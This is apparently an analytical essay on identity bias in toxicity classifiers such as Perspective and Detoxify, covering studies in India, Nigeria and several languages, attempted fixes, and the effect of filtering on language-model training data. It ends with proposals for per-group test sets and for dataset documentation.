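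They then put the nouns and names into 33 template sentences, ranging from harmless to hostile, and sorted the words by how much they changed the scores. In India, "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist" were among the words that raised scores most for sentences in the middle of the range, which suggests bias. Obvious insults raised almost every sentence to a high score. Some local slurs had little or no effect, which suggests that Perspective didn't recognise them.

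Twenty-five people from each country then rated how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than the words that barely affected Perspective's scores, so that group's larger effect was probably a mistake. Nigerian raters found the equivalent group more offensive than the researchers had expected, so a team abroad could have mistaken some reasonable scores for bias.

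Ghosh and colleagues warn that the Indian raters may over-represent the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. Such a panel could easily miss an insult to Dalits.

A classifier trained on Civil Comments had some of the same biases. Ghosh and colleagues' first step picked out 150 words for it, all of which it had also picked out for Perspective. They tried three fixes on the 120 of these words with enough examples:

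- Deleting every training comment that contained one of the words made the classifier worse on most measures of bias.
- Replacing the words with a blank marker also made it worse on most measures. The underlying language model had probably learned the associations before it saw any of Jigsaw's data.
- Extra training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each word raised the average BPSN AUC, the measure that reflects false alarms, only from 0.88 to 0.90.

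So even a team that has found the missing groups may struggle to fix the classifier.

Later classifiers still work better in some languages than in others. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets in eight languages. They tested Perspective, several open models and the language model GPT-5.1. No system could find most of the hate speech in any language without also flagging a lot of text that wasn't hate speech, and results were especially poor for non-European languages.

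English did worse than several other European languages, so English having more data doesn't fully explain these failures. But the consequences differ greatly between languages. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, moderators reviewed the tweets that a classifier and early engagement ranked highest. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate in German. Doing the same in Arabic took at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifier was less accurate.

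### From comment labels to language models

Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, Detoxify classifies swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Researchers who replace Perspective with Detoxify will therefore still have to check how it classifies dialect and reclaimed words.

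Detoxify, a classifier built on Jigsaw's labels, can influence even data sets that community members label. Chance and colleagues used it to choose the posts for their study of reclaimed slurs, keeping only those with very high or very low scores for attacks on identity. The raters therefore never saw posts with middling scores, which may include some of the most ambiguous uses of the slurs.

Classifiers also affect what language models learn, because developers use them to filter training text. Hartmann and colleagues write that Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective this way, and that Cohere has reported a related method. Because Perspective flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, filtering removes a disproportionate share of this text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models learn less about these communities.

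As a rough illustration, suppose that 2% of a collection of harmless text is in African-American English, and a filter makes the same errors as the classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the larger set of tweets. The filter would remove 26% of this text and 4.5% of the rest. The share in African-American English would fall by roughly a fifth, from 2% to about 1.6%. A real filter could remove more or less, depending on its cut-off and the kind of text.

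Jigsaw's identity list determined which groups Jigsaw could easily test its classifier on and try to protect, though the list didn't cause the dialect errors. Other developers then used the classifier for purposes far beyond comment sections.

### The case for a partial list

Borkan and colleagues never presented the list as complete. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Perspective severely, but they credit Jigsaw with publishing its own failures and running a public competition about them, which is rare among companies. They also warn that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about the system, and that closed competitors may be just as bad.

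Even a partial list of identity labels can reveal serious bias in a classifier. *Fisher-Glass Learning* reports one that correctly classified only 44% of the non-toxic comments about Black people and flagged the rest as toxic.

An unlimited list would also have produced labels too noisy to use. If a rater has a 1% chance of wrongly ticking each option, 21% of ratings will contain at least one false mark with 24 options, and 87% with 200. Majority voting would remove most isolated mistakes, but raters would also overlook options on a long form. Most of the added groups would still have too few comments for a useful test.

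These seem good reasons for Jigsaw to have kept its list short in 2019, but they are weaker reasons for later researchers to shorten it further. They also don't justify calling a classifier fair because it did well on eight identities. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* at least names all eight, so its readers can see which groups the worst-group result covers.

### Testing the missing groups

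A separate small test set for each missing group avoids most of the problems of a long list. Suppose a team collects 200 harmless comments about Dalits and a classifier flags 20% of them. The margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from a background rate of 5%. With five raters per comment, the test set requires 1,000 ratings. Thirty such sets would require 30,000, or about 1% of the identity ratings that Jigsaw collected for its training data.

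This measures only false alarms. To learn how often a classifier misses abuse of Dalits, the team would need a similar number of abusive comments, and people would have to read them. The result also depends on how the team finds the comments. A search for the word "Dalit" would leave out comments that use only names or euphemisms for particular castes.

Template sentences are a cheaper first check, but they leave out indirect mentions of identity. According to Klu and Sethi, the HolisticBias term list has 594 main terms covering 14 types of identity. Their own lexicon is much longer but covers only three types.

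Members of the group are well placed to find indirect mentions, and some organisations have started collecting their own data. GAY45's *Hate Becomes Evidence* describes how a clip of a conversation about non-binary identity spread through Brazilian social media and drew more mockery and threats than staff at Código Não Binário could track. In February 2026 the organisation launched its own AI system and archive of hate speech. Such an archive is a good source of abusive examples, but a test for false alarms also needs ordinary, friendly comments.

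A paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center argues that communities should have a continuing role in labelling derogatory speech. That seems right, since slurs change and a test set from 2019 will miss new ones. But members of a community often disagree about the same post, so a test set should keep their individual answers. Organisers should also record who took part, because a panel of Indian raters may include no Dalits and a panel of LGBTQ raters may include few transgender people.

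Documentation is the cheapest remedy, and anyone who publishes a data set or a test result can provide it now. For Civil Comments, a useful record would state:

- which groups had no option on the form, such as castes, immigrants and age groups
- which comments nobody checked for identity
- which labels a later user merged or dropped, with the number of toxic and non-toxic comments for each
- which languages and dialects the test covered, and whether the raters knew them

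A researcher who reports worst-group accuracy on WILDS could add a sentence saying the test has no separate results for disabled, Asian, Latino, Jewish or transgender people. Anyone choosing a classifier for a website would then know which tests they still had to run, though the classifier itself would be no better for these groups.
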